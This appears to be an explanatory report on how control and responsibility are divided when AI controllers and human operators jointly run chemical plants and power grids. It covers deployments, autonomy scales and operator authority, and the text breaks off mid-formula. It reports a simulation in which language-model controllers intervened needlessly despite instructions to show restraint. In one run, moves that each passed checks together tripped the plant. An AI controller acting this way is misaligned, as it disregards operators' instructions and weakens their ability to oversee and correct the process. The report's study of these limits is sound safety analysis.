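# Assigning responsibility when AI and human operators share control of a physical system

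## What does it mean for an AI system and human operators to share control?

Machines and people jointly control chemical plants, refineries, waterworks and power grids. Automatic equipment holds temperatures, flows and voltages near their targets, while an operator in the control room watches and adjusts the process. The owner, the company that runs the plant, may now add software trained on data. Some of this software only gives advice, but an AI controller itself sets valves, targets or the output of power stations.

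When an AI controller and an operator both influence a process, people can easily confuse who had control with who was responsible for an accident. Control depends on who could change what the process did, and at what moment. Responsibility has several meanings, and different people may be responsible in different senses.

### From one valve to a whole plant

In a reactor that has to stay at 120 °C, a sensor measures the temperature and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with the setpoint, the target value of 120 °C, and sends a command to an actuator, here the valve that lets in cooling water. The water cools the reactor, the sensor measures the change, and the cycle repeats. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this a control loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). Operational technology is programmable equipment that acts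 on the physical world.

The controller's arithmetic is often simple. A proportional-integral controller, a very common type, adds two terms: valve movement = a × error + b × accumulated error. If a is 4 percent per degree and the reactor is at 123 °C, 3 degrees above its target, the first term opens the valve by 12 percent. The second term keeps growing as long as any error remains, so the controller eventually corrects even a small, persistent error. An engineer who knows a and b can calculate how the valve will respond to any history of readings.

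A large plant has many such loops, and higher layers choose their setpoints. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement. The loops at the bottom act within seconds. Above them, a supervisory controller, usually a model predictive controller, uses the latest measurements and a model of the plant to predict the effects of possible moves. It picks the sequence that stays closest to the targets without crossing a limit, applies only the first move, then repeats the calculation with fresh data. At the top, an optimiser calculates every few hours or days which operating point would earn the most at current prices and passes it to the supervisory controller.

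A distributed control system, the network of computers that connects the site, carries setpoints down to the controllers and readings back up, and feeds the operator's screens. The operator can change a setpoint, retune a controller, or switch a loop to manual and move the valve directly. On a quiet shift, the operator rarely needs to do any of this. Alhazmi (2026) points out in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* that the hard part of the job begins when a severe disturbance, worn equipment or a failed analyser breaks the assumptions that the automatic layers depend on.

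A safety instrumented system brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold that engineers set beforehand. It has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, and is often independent of the ordinary control system so that a fault in one does not disable the other, although according to NIST some modern designs let the two exchange data. It works the same way whether the AI or a human operator is in control.

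A grid control room has much the same layers, spread over a region instead of a single site.

| Layer | Chemical plant | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Field equipment | Sensors, valves, pumps | Meters, breakers, transformers |
| Local control | Loop controllers | Control units in substations; each power station's own control system |
| Central control | Distributed control system | SCADA ("supervisory control and data acquisition"), which gathers readings from remote sites and sends commands back |
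| Setting of targets | Optimiser | Dispatch, which fixes how much each station generates |
| Last line of protection | Safety instrumented system | Protective relays, which open a breaker when they detect a fault |

Relays act on their own local programming, without instructions from the control centre. In this they resemble a safety instrumented system, but shutting down a chemical plant usually makes it safer, whereas a grid that loses a large generator has to supply the same load with less generation. In a scenario NIST describes, a communications network fails and the control centre can no longer monitor the grid. A generating unit then goes offline, a substation loses power, and the resulting imbalance blacks out a wide area.

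### Four ways to divide control

In shared control, a human and a machine influence a process during the same period. For example, an operator may adjust the feed to a reactor by hand while an AI controller adjusts the cooling, and both affect the temperature. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes the two inputs as combining into one final control action. This makes shared control the hardest arrangement in which to determine each party's contribution afterwards, since the temperature record shows only the combined effect.

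In traded control, the AI and the operator take turns. For example, an AI controller runs a distillation column during steady production, and the operator takes over for a start-up and later hands control back. At any moment one of them is in charge, provided that the operator has noticed the handover and the software has registered it.

Under supervisory control the machine acts while the human sets goals, watches and steps in when needed. The operator specifies a purity for the product and limits on pressure, and the AI controller moves the setpoints within them. (Control engineers also use "supervisory" for the layer of software above the loops, which has nothing to do with human supervision.)

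In mixed-initiative control, either the operator or the AI controller can start a transfer of control. The AI controller hands the column back when an analyser fails, and the operator can take it back at will. *A mini-review on mobile manipulators with Variable Autonomy*, a robotics survey, distinguishes this from systems in which only the human or only the machine can make the switch.

Researchers use these terms differently. The same survey classifies supervisory control as a type of shared control, while *Model-Augmented Haptic Telemanipulation*, another robotics paper, uses "mixed initiative" to cover both. A contract or accident report that uses only the term "shared control" therefore doesn't specify what the operator and the AI could each do. One plant can also combine several arrangements. For example, the operator and the optimiser can trade control of production targets while the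 operator and an AI controller share control of a valve.

### Approving an action and stopping one

Any of these arrangements also needs a rule about authority, which is permission given in advance to take or block an action. Suppose an AI controller calculates that the feed should fall by 25 percent. If the operator must approve the change, nothing happens until somebody confirms it. If the operator may only stop the change, the feed falls unless somebody intervenes in time. An operator who does nothing, whether busy, asleep or unsure, therefore blocks the change under the first rule and allows it under the second.

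*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with partners in six other countries, distinguishes software that only recommends actions from software that acts directly. People use "human in the loop" for both, which hides the difference. When software only recommends, operators can put the recommendation through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. When it acts directly, the agencies urge caution, "as problems can escalate before operators become aware of them".

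Approval is the stronger power, but an operator who approves actions one by one can miss the harm they cause together. Alhazmi put language models in charge of a simulated chemical plant. The models could change setpoints, switch on ready-made control loops or run prepared procedures, but could not operate valves directly. An automatic check screened every proposal, usually by simulating the next six hours. In one run, the model GLM-5.2 made five moves in response to a disturbance that the ordinary loops would have absorbed. Each move passed the check, but together they drained a vessel, and the plant tripped about seven hours after the last move. An operator approving the moves one at a time would probably have found each one reasonable.

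### What a learned controller changes

Older automation follows written rules, so an engineer can read them and say why a valve closed. A machine-learned controller gets its behaviour from data. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, call such systems "under-specified" because their makers supply a goal and examples but not full instructions for reaching it. How much this matters depends on how the learned part is used. Himmel and colleagues describe using it either as the model of the plant inside an otherwise conventional controller or as a replacement for the control rule itself. In the first case, an engineer can still inspect the step from prediction to action.

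A trained neural network that nobody alters gives the same output for the same input every time, but its behavior is hard to predict when inputs are unlike its training data. Plants often produce such inputs because equipment fouls and ages, owners modify the design, and old records stop describing the present process. CISA lists the resulting loss of accuracy, known as model drift, among the main risks, along with the difficulty of explaining an output and the burden of false alarms. Language models are also hard to predict because their makers usually build in some randomness, so the same request can produce different answers.

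Retraining corrects drift, and Himmel and colleagues count easy retraining as an advantage. Some designs update the model between production batches or even while the plant runs. But an operator's experience with the controller last month may then be a poor guide to how it behaves now.

Alhazmi's simulation gives a rough idea of the size of the effect for language models. In 60 runs where the right course was to leave the plant alone, four model configurations intervened in 40, even though they had been told to show restraint and had an exact six-hour forecast. A simple table of alarm rules intervened in 4 of 15 such runs, and full conventional control in none. Only one of the 40 needless interventions tripped the plant. The models also kept production going in 59 of 60 runs in which the basic loops alone would have tripped, and their final diagnosis of the fault was right about 60 percent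 of the time, against 8 percent for the rule table. But full conventional control avoided every trip of this kind and produced more. Because the study simulated one plant and had no human operators, it suggests only that a capable learned controller may act when nobody expects it to.

### The kinds of responsibility

Porter and colleagues, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, find four meanings in the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O."

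Causal responsibility means having contributed to the outcome. Under one suggested test, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. An accident normally has many causes in this sense, and the test does not single out any of them as *the* cause. They can include people, companies, programs and storms.

Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a job. Porter and colleagues add that a properly assigned role should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. Roles in control rooms can easily be unachievable. Douer and Meyer describe a "double bind" in which an operator has a duty to keep the process safe but lacks the authority to act on that duty.

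A person is morally responsible for a result, and so can fittingly be blamed or praised for it, only if they helped cause it, could in practice have done otherwise, and were in a position to foresee it. Blame also requires that the person fell short of a duty or of the ordinary standard of care for others. Porter and colleagues illustrate this with an invented collision at sea. A crewless ship loses its link to the remote operator, and its software then fails to recognise another vessel through badly maintained cameras. The operator is not responsible for failing to steer, since they had no way to do so, but might be responsible for failing to warn the other crew if they could have done that.

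Legal responsibility, or liability, is a duty to pay compensation or face a penalty. In the common-law tort of negligence, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm within the scope of that duty. Under other rules, the claimant has to show less. For example, an employer may have to pay for an employee's negligence, and a manufacturer for a defective product.

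On this account, an AI controller can be responsible only in the sense of being a cause or having tasks. No legal system treats it as a person, so it cannot be liable. Porter and colleagues also argue that it cannot deserve blame, because it cannot choose to act otherwise. Other philosophers reach the same conclusion on the grounds that it lacks consciousness or understanding. Companies, by contrast, can hold duties, owe compensation and, on the prevailing philosophical view, deserve blame.

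Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. A person can be accountable without having done anything wrong. Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" more narrowly, to mean deserving blame.

### One wrong alarm

Suppose a plant uses a learned alarm program that estimates the liquid level in a vessel from other readings. The owner switches to a thicker feedstock. The vendor has warned in writing that the program needs retraining after such a change, and arranging the retraining is the process engineer's job. The plant manager has read the warning but orders the retraining delayed by a month to protect production. One night the program signals that the vessel is about to overflow, although the level is normal. The operator follows the written procedure and opens the drain. The vessel empties, a pump runs dry, its seal fails,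 and hot liquid burns a visiting tanker driver.

The false alarm and the opening of the drain both caused the leak, because the remaining conditions would not have produced it if either had been absent. The engineer's role went unfulfilled, because the engineer had a duty to arrange the retraining but could not do so once the manager forbade it. The manager is most clearly to blame, having known of the danger and been able to choose otherwise. The operator could also have left the drain shut, but had no reason to doubt the alarm. The driver would most likely claim compensation from the owner, as the manager's employer. The operator and the owner must each still give the inquiry an account of the night, and the owner must also account for the program's output because the program cannot.

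Small changes to the story shift the blame without changing the causes. If a working gauge next to the alarm had shown a normal level, and the operator had been trained to check it, the operator could have known the level was normal and would bear more of the blame. If instead there had been no warning from the vendor or any other sign that the new feedstock mattered, it would be hard to blame anyone very much, which philosophers call a responsibility gap, though the owner might still have to pay.

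## How much control do AI systems already have over plants and grids?

Most of the control in a large plant is already automatic, and little of it comes from machine learning. In November 2026 Vimal Kapur, chief executive of the automation company Honeywell Technologies, said that refineries, hospitals and data centres mostly run themselves, "maybe 95%", and leave the exceptions to people (Lichtenberg 2026, *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex*). The figure is his impression, and it covers automation built since the 1970s, most of which follows written rules.

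Companies now add learned software to existing control systems. Some of it controls equipment directly, and some only advises the operator or waits for approval. The best-documented cases of direct control each cover a small part of a site, such as two valves, one gas-treatment unit or the cooling of a building. Nearly all the figures come from companies that sell the software or have bought it.

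### Data-centre cooling

In 2018, Google gave AI software direct control of the cooling in its data centres. Two years earlier, its AI laboratory, DeepMind, had built a program that recommended cooling settings, but staff had to apply them and found that this took too much effort and supervision. The 2018 software read thousands of sensors every five minutes and used neural networks to predict how different combinations of settings would change energy use. It chose the combination with the lowest predicted use that met a set of safety constraints. The site's own control system checked the choice again before carrying it out, and operators could leave AI mode at any time. Google reported energy savings of about 12 percent at first and about 30 percent after some months.

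With the change, the staff went from approving the software's actions to being able to stop them.

### Two valves at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, has used an AI controller on a distillation column at its Yokkaichi plant since 2022. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. The plant has to hold the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. Two valves largely determine the result. The plant had previously tried to automate them with ordinary control loops and with more advanced control software, but both failed because of changes in the weather and other disturbances. Operators therefore had to adjust the valves frequently by hand.

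*"A world's first" is now routine*, a page for prospective customers from the control-system maker Yokogawa, describes an algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), which the company developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually learns to favour the actions that score well. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the institute, said in a joint company statement (Yokogawa, 2023) that the key is the design of the scoring rule, and that building knowledge of process control into it makes the result more reliable. The people who write the rule therefore influence every later movement of the valves without choosing any of them individually.

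The project began in August 2020 and had three steps:

1. Engineers built a model of the plant on a simulator, and the algorithm learned there by trial and error. It had no contact with the real column.
2. Plant staff and Yokogawa evaluated and refined the resulting controller. It now proposed valve settings for the real column, and operators typed them into the distributed control system. At this stage the AI was an adviser.
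3. After safety checks, the AI controller set the two valves directly.

The first run under direct control lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. After a maintenance shutdown, the test resumed and continued for about a year, during which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. The plant's staff say it works within 5 percent either side of the target level, and they would like to narrow that to about 2 percent.

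The two companies say the controller cut steam use by 40 percent. Yokogawa specifies in a footnote that this is relative to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure doesn't describe the whole plant. The figure also compares the AI with people working two valves by hand, and one staff member said a person cannot work both at once. A better conventional controller might have saved some of the same steam, but the plant had tried conventional control without success.

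During the 35 days, operators telephoned a member of the production team several times to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The staff told Yokogawa that they had "no worries at all" themselves, because the plant has safety instrumentation and anyone could "simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS [distributed control system] operation".

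The calls suggest that this was less simple for the people on shift. They apparently could switch the AI off, but some were unsure they had the authority or wanted a second opinion first. If the level had gone badly wrong while an operator was on the phone, an inquiry would have had to decide whether the operator could really have prevented it. Returning to normal operation also meant controlling these two valves by hand, since the ordinary automation had never managed them. The same staff say the operators now feel comfortable leaving the valves to the AI, and put its reliability at "100%".

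The companies' accounts of the control model differ. In the 2023 statement, they said the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during the shutdown. On its customer page, Yokogawa says a new, more stable version began work in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both could be true if the engineers changed the model for other reasons, but investigators would need to know exactly which version was running when an accident happened.

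In both accounts, the controller has authority over two valves on one column. The staff hoped to use the same method in the polymerisation plant downstream, but expected that to be difficult.

### A gas plant, and a product for sale

In October 2025 Yokogawa announced a larger installation at the oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (*Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents*, Gas Processing News, 2025). Several coordinated FKDPP agents directly control acid gas removal, the stage that uses liquid amine to strip carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide out of natural gas. Yokogawa again trained the agents on a simulator, then introduced them in three phases until they ran the core of the unit. It connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions would still apply.

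The companies initially reported a 10 to 15 percent cut in amine and steam use, about 5 percent less electricity use, and a "significant decrease in operator manual intervention". They were still evaluating the installation when they published these results. The decrease in interventions alone doesn't show whether the agents seldom needed correcting or operators had stopped correcting them. Using several agents also makes it harder to trace a cause afterwards. When pressure in the unit swings, engineers may have to separate the effects of several learned controllers before they can examine the operator's actions.

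Direct AI control is also becoming an ordinary product. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces a new version of the company's main production control system, on sale from 19 November 2026. AI functions come as standard, with support for "AI control" and built-in "AI estimation". Owners may therefore get the option of an AI controller through a routine upgrade, though the announcement doesn't show how many will turn it on.

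### Honeywell's trial at Ruwais

The petrochemical company Borouge has a more ambitious aim for its Ruwais complex in Abu Dhabi, to create what it calls the industry's first "AI-driven control room" (Borouge, 2025). According to Zawya's *Borouge collaborates with Yokogawa on autonomous AI control room* (2025), the company arranged separate trials with Honeywell at the Borouge 2 plant's cracker and with Yokogawa at the Borouge 3 plant's cracker. A cracker heats hydrocarbons until they break into the smaller molecules used to make plastics.

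Borouge declared Honeywell's trial in live production a success in January 2026. The company said the results showed the potential for up to 20 percent more efficiency, 20 percent less downtime and up to 15 percent lower operating costs (*Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility*, 2026). These figures are projections, not gains the plant had already made. Borouge's next step was to "assess opportunities to scale" the technology, so it was not yet running across the whole complex.

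In June, Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, the product behind the trial. The company said the product makes "recommendations and automated decisions" and can act on the operator's behalf to resolve abnormal situations. Across several pilots, it predicted trouble an average of 5 to 10 minutes before the alarm. That could be enough time for an operator to check a proposal, but some warnings may have been much shorter than the average, and Honeywell gave no rate of false predictions.

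In these announcements, neither company listed the decisions that the software made alone at Ruwais. Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) describes the clearest example of the software acting alone, from a talk by Honeywell product manager Colin Hams. When a sensor drifts, the software can replace its reading with a calculated value without waiting for anyone.

Even a small correction of this kind can affect the plant, because the control loops act on whatever reading they receive. In the reactor loop described earlier, which moves the cooling valve by 4 percent per degree, a calculated temperature 2 degrees too low would close the valve by 8 percent, and the loop would keep closing it as long as the temperature appeared too low. The AI would have caused this movement without operating the valve directly. An operator could still see a normal temperature,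 because the screen may also show the calculated value.

Hams also said that process experts verify every situation before the software can use it on shift. A small language model turns the plant's written procedures into automated instructions, and the experts check these so that the software does not make up a response on the spot. Part of the decision therefore belongs to an expert who approved the instructions, perhaps months before the event. But the software still has to identify the situation, which one of its agents does using machine learning on historical data. A sound procedure can do harm if the software applies it to the wrong fault.

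Honeywell's staff have not described the operator's role consistently. Graeme Laycock, director of user experience for the company's process automation business, said that the software can "enact changes OK'd by the user", but also that users can pause it, review its plan and allow it to act or not. Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user's elbow* quotes him as concluding, "In any case, the operator is still in control." Approving each change is different from being able to pause the software, because a replaced sensor reading may take effect before anyone thinks of pausing. The product may well work differently for different actions, in which case an owner would need a list showing which rule applies to each.

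Honeywell did not say in its announcement who is responsible for an automated decision that turns out badly. It did not mention whether the operator must review such decisions, whether Borouge accepted responsibility for them, or what Honeywell would owe if its software were at fault. It did say that the product can increase "the operator's scope of responsibilities" and help less experienced people run a plant with a veteran's knowledge. In context, "responsibilities" seems to mean duties, such as watching more equipment. But an operator with more to watch and less experience would find it harder to catch the software's mistakes, and could still be the first person asked to explain them in an inquiry.

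### Software that waits for approval

Honeywell's other customers have mostly tried using parts of the same technology to give advice. Chevron uses it to guide operators through alarms, and TotalEnergies uses it to warn of disturbances in the steam supply. ADNOC Gas tested the agents that look for faulty sensors and unusual process behaviour, and Control Global again describes the results as potential.

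Its rival Emerson sells AI agents for power stations and waterworks that run in the background and alert the operator, but act only with human approval. One checks for control loops that oscillate or are poorly tuned and recommends changes for engineers to review. Emerson says operators "retain full control." That accurately describes who gives permission, but an owner can't infer from it how carefully a busy operator will read each recommendation.

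Honeywell has been more cautious with buildings than with refineries. Its Forge Cognition platform, launched in October 2026, has manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, but the company has kept the autonomous mode switched off. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell* that Suresh Venkatarayalu, the chief technology officer, expected to keep it off for "probably next two to three years", after which customers would decide. In April Kapur had predicted systems that are "more augmented and less autonomous", a milder description than the "autonomous control rooms" of the June announcement.

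Software that only gives advice can still affect what an operator is able to do. Honeywell tested the platform on about 900 pieces of equipment at the headquarters of the chipmaker Nvidia, where 90 to 95 percent of the alarms in the security and access system were false, according to Venkatarayalu. Honeywell trained a language model to sort real alarms from noise, and claims it cuts unnecessary alerts from the building management system by up to 90 percent. Staff can open each classified alarm and mark whether they agree. The filter doesn't control any equipment, but if it dismisses a real alarm, the operator may never look at the fault.

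### Grid control rooms

Grid operators have long let software send instructions to power stations. Automatic generation control, for example, adjusts the output of selected stations every few seconds to hold the grid's frequency steady. It controls the stations directly, but it follows a written formula rather than a learned model. Machine learning has mostly been used to forecast demand, wind and sunshine. Scheduling software takes these forecasts as inputs, so a bad forecast can change what stations produce.

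The newer tools for control rooms give operators advice. In 2024 the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory set out a design for eGridGPT, a language model that would help operators interpret procedures and events and suggest what to do. A digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid, would test the suggestions before the operator decides. In 2025 California's system operator announced plans to pilot Genie, a program from the software company OATI that summarises reports of lines or power stations being out of service, which engineers otherwise have to read themselves. A summary that leaves out something important could mislead them, but the program would not open a breaker or change a station's output.

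A Chinese project came closer to direct control. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation and Control* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype installed in the control centre of State Grid's Jiangsu company, where it exchanged data with the energy management system every five minutes. Its agents learned to calculate, in under a second, actions that would keep voltages within limits and reduce line losses. The researchers tested them in numerical studies on snapshots of the real grid. The results show that learned software can produce suitable commands fast enough for a control room, but not that the utility let those commands go straight to its equipment.

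None of these cases involves a system operator letting an AI controller dispatch power stations without approval, though a utility could be doing so without having published it. Grid operators also have reasons to move more slowly than chemical companies. A mistake can black out a whole region, and North American reliability standards require certified people in the control room. Direct AI control may well arrive first at the edges of the grid, where individual owners decide. Robert M. Lee, chief executive of the industrial security company Dragos, writes that some owners are already exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms (Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*).

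### How well owners can see what the AI is doing

Lee's main concern is that owners often cannot reconstruct an incident even without AI. They need to find out whether the cause was a cyberattack, a malfunction or an operator's error. "Too many cannot", in Lee's words, because they monitor only their office networks or have invested too little in monitoring the equipment that runs the process. With an AI controller, they must also rule out decisions that nobody in the room made. Lee also reports that boards and investors are pressing for quick adoption, which shortens testing and weakens the scrutiny of new vendors.

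If a wind farm shuts down unexpectedly and its owner has no record of the commands it received, the owner could easily blame the AI or the operator for an intruder's command. Dragos found that hostile groups had moved on to mapping control loops, which included stealing configuration files and alarm data. In December 2025, one such group attacked Polish energy systems, including some that manage renewable generation, where owners are also introducing AI.

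The evidence for this lack of visibility is weaker than the warning suggests. "Too many" is unquantified, and Dragos sells the monitoring that Lee recommends. Lee's firmest figures are for ransomware, which companies with comprehensive monitoring of their industrial systems detected and contained in an average of 5 days, compared with 42 days across the industry. Monitoring may explain only part of the gap, because companies that pay for thorough monitoring probably differ in other ways, such as having more security staff. The figures also don't directly measure how long it takes to trace a fault to an AI controller.

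In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) similarly argue that US infrastructure is adopting AI faster than owners and governments can guard against the risks. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems they still have. They also expect AI to gradually replace some of the workforce, which would leave people fewer chances to intervene in real time or reverse course. At Yokkaichi, the staff could plan on stopping the AI because operators who had worked the two valves by hand were still there to take over.

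## How can the degree of AI control be defined and measured?

In the 2022 trial at Yokkaichi, the AI controller operated two valves day and night for 35 days. Yokogawa's *An autonomous plant requires more than just technology* reports that "a chemical plant ran autonomously for 35 days". The duration is correct, but a reader of that sentence alone would think the AI had run the whole plant.

The degree of AI control is how much the AI decides about what happens to the process, and its value depends on the measure chosen. Engineers have proposed scales for classifying designs, a formula for combining human and machine commands, and several counts based on a plant's operating records. Two of these counts can give results as different as 5 percent and 92 percent for the same night.

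### Ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. They arranged the ways of dividing the work between human and computer into ten levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated the list in a shorter form that later writers often use. In paraphrase:

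1. The computer gives no help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only if the human asks.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
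10. It decides everything and ignores the human.

At Yokkaichi the AI was at level 4 while operators typed in the settings it proposed. It rose to about level 7 when it began to set the valves directly, provided that the screens showed every move.

The operator's responsibility changes most between levels 5 and 6, where the operator goes from approving actions to stopping them. From level 7 to level 9, the computer has the same control over the process, and only what the operator is told changes. That can still affect blame, because an operator who never hears of an action can hardly foresee its result.

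The scale leaves out some things that matter in a control room. Level 6 doesn't specify how long the operator has to veto an action, so a system that allows ten seconds ranks the same as one that allows ten minutes. No level covers switching the computer off once it has started to act, although this was the main power that operators had at Yokkaichi and in Google's data centres.

### Four stages, each with its own level

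A single level also doesn't show which part of the job the computer does. Parasuraman and his co-authors therefore divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level, from low to high. In a plant, the stages might be reading the sensors, working out that a column is filling up, deciding to open the drain further, and moving the valve.

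This distinguishes systems that would look the same if control were rated with a single number. Honeywell's alarm filter does much of the analysis but takes no physical action. The Yokkaichi AI did most of the analysis and choosing while operators were typing in the settings it recommended, but a person carried out every action.

In *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI*, Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues (2022) analysed a 2019 telephone survey of more than 8,000 employees at about 2,000 German companies. Employees rated how often technology gave them instructions, for example about their next step, and the average was about 2.3 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Those who received more instructions from computers and communication systems also reported more physical strain and less freedom to organise their work. Niehaus and colleagues conclude that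 a substantial part of automation affects decisions and leaves the physical work to people. Their conclusion rests on correlations, and the survey covered workplace technology in general rather than AI controllers. But if the conclusion is right, judging control only by who does the physical work would overestimate how much these employees control.

Later researchers have partly returned to a single scale. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, call the degree of automation lower when an aid only diagnoses a situation and higher when it also advises what to do. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes how far software can turn a request into a plan from how many of the plan's steps can run without a person. Counting steps ignores how dangerous each step is, so a plan with nine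 automatic steps and one manual step is 90 percent automatic even if the manual step is the only dangerous one.

The four stages also don't show how much of the plant the AI controls. An AI controller that fully runs two valves has the same profile as one that fully runs forty.

### Autonomy levels for process plants

Suppliers of control systems prefer scales modelled on those for self-driving cars. In 2018, Gamer and Isaksson's *Autonomous systems* proposed six levels for industrial equipment from their employer, ABB. The levels are based mainly on the scope of the automated task and the role of the human. *The Autonomous Industrial Plant* (Gamer, Hoernicke and colleagues, 2019) examined how far the process industry could go towards full autonomy. Isaksson and Gamer's *Autonomous systems – five years on* reports that the German industrial network Plattform Industrie 4.0 also published ABB's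 levels. The network's wording appears in *Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Automation* (2021), a paper from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association. Yokogawa's *Symbiotic autonomy in the process industry* presents its own scale.

| Level | ABB, from Gamer and Isaksson | Plattform Industrie 4.0, from ZVEI | Yokogawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy, though ordinary automation may be extensive | People have full control, without assistance | Many manual operations, with instructions on paper (levels 0 and 1 together) |
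| 1 | Decision support or remote assistance | Help with selected functions; people make all decisions | The control system runs some production processes (levels 0 and 1 together) |
| 2 | The system takes control for limited periods when the operator asks | Partial autonomy in clearly defined areas; people set some goals | The ordinary control system runs most processes; people handle anything abnormal |
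| 3 | The system takes control in certain situations; people confirm its solutions or act as a fallback | Limited autonomy in larger areas; the system warns of problems and people confirm solutions | Some components learn and adapt; people coordinate them |
| 4 | The system has full control in certain situations and learns from its past actions | The system adapts within set boundaries; people can supervise or intervene in an emergency | Most subsystems run and coordinate themselves under set conditions; otherwise operators take over |
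| 5 | Full autonomy in all situations | Full autonomy in all areas; nobody need be present | The whole plant runs without people |

A refinery with hundreds of automatic loops and no machine learning is at level 2 on Yokogawa's scale, but could be at level 0 on ABB's. A contract that promises "level 3" therefore means little unless it names the scale. *Status of Accelerator Automation in the Community* (2026) describes another level 3, for particle accelerators, at which the machine keeps itself stable and operators step in only when its goals or operating conditions change. At ABB's level 3, people may have to confirm individual solutions.

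*Industrial AI and autonomous manufacturing* (2019), a set of ABB slides, lists the human's job at each level: the human specifies setpoints at level 1, specifies intent at level 2, confirms or acts as a fallback at level 3, supervises at level 4, and is absent at level 5. This list is probably the most useful part of the scale for an owner because it shows what skills and staff each level needs.

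The scales also tend to mix control with responsibility. In ABB's scale, the human stays in active control up to level 2 and is passive at most from level 3. Control Global's *Industrial autonomy* describes operators as the "lead actors responsible for control" up to level 2, with the autonomous system taking more of the lead at levels 3 and 4. Plattform Industrie 4.0 gives people "full responsibility" at levels 1 and 2 but does not use the word "responsibility" from level 3 upwards. *Defining Ship Autonomy by Characteristic Factors* (Rødseth, 2018) describes levels of autonomy as ways of sharing responsibility between human and machine.

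A supplier's scale can't determine who is to blame or who has to pay. Gamer and Isaksson acknowledge that the legal issues are unresolved for accidents that happen while the system is in control. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human machine system performance* (2014) points out that society may still hold a person responsible overall after designers have reduced that person to a passive monitor.

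### A level describes a design

All of these scales classify a system by how its designers expect people to use it. In practice, an operator may switch the system off or approve every proposal without reading it. At Yokogawa's level 4, operators must take over when conditions fall outside the set limits. The division of work that the level describes is therefore most likely to break down during the incidents that inquiries investigate.

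Advice at the same level of the ten-level scale can also differ in influence. Pharmer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which students steered a simulated ship with a decision aid that stayed at level 4 and was right about 87 percent of the time. The students followed it 89 percent of the time when it recommended turning right, which the navigation rules favoured, and 63 percent of the time when it recommended turning left. The 89 percent figure probably overstates the aid's influence, since many students would have turned right anyway.

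One remedy is to base the level on behaviour. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of software that manages IT services, sets the level by the strongest action a system takes without a new human decision, regardless of the number of AI agents or the size of the model. In a plant, this rule would separate an AI controller that acts alone from one that could but always waits for approval. But because the rule considers only the strongest action, a controller that once opened a valve without approval would rank as high as one that does so routinely.

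### Mixing two commands

Robotics researchers have a continuous measure. When a person drives a robot with a joystick and software helps to steer, the software can combine their two commands:

u = a × u_AI + (1 − a) × u_human

Here u is the command the robot receives, and a is the weight of the AI's command, from 0 to 1. Suppose the same formula controlled a valve. If the operator commands 40 percent open, the AI commands 60 percent and a is 0.75, the valve opens to 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55 percent. Papers differ in which command they attach the weight to. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020), for example, attaches it to the human's command and keeps it constant.

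The formula is simple, but choosing the weight is hard. According to *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022), it depends on the task, on the user's skill, intentions and preferences, and on how uncertain the robot's own plan is. Some designs change the weight from moment to moment. *A Blended Human-Robot Shared Control Framework to Handle Drift and Latency* (2018) calculates the human's weight as

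max(0, 1 − d/d₀) × max(0, 1 − (Δ/Δ₀)²)

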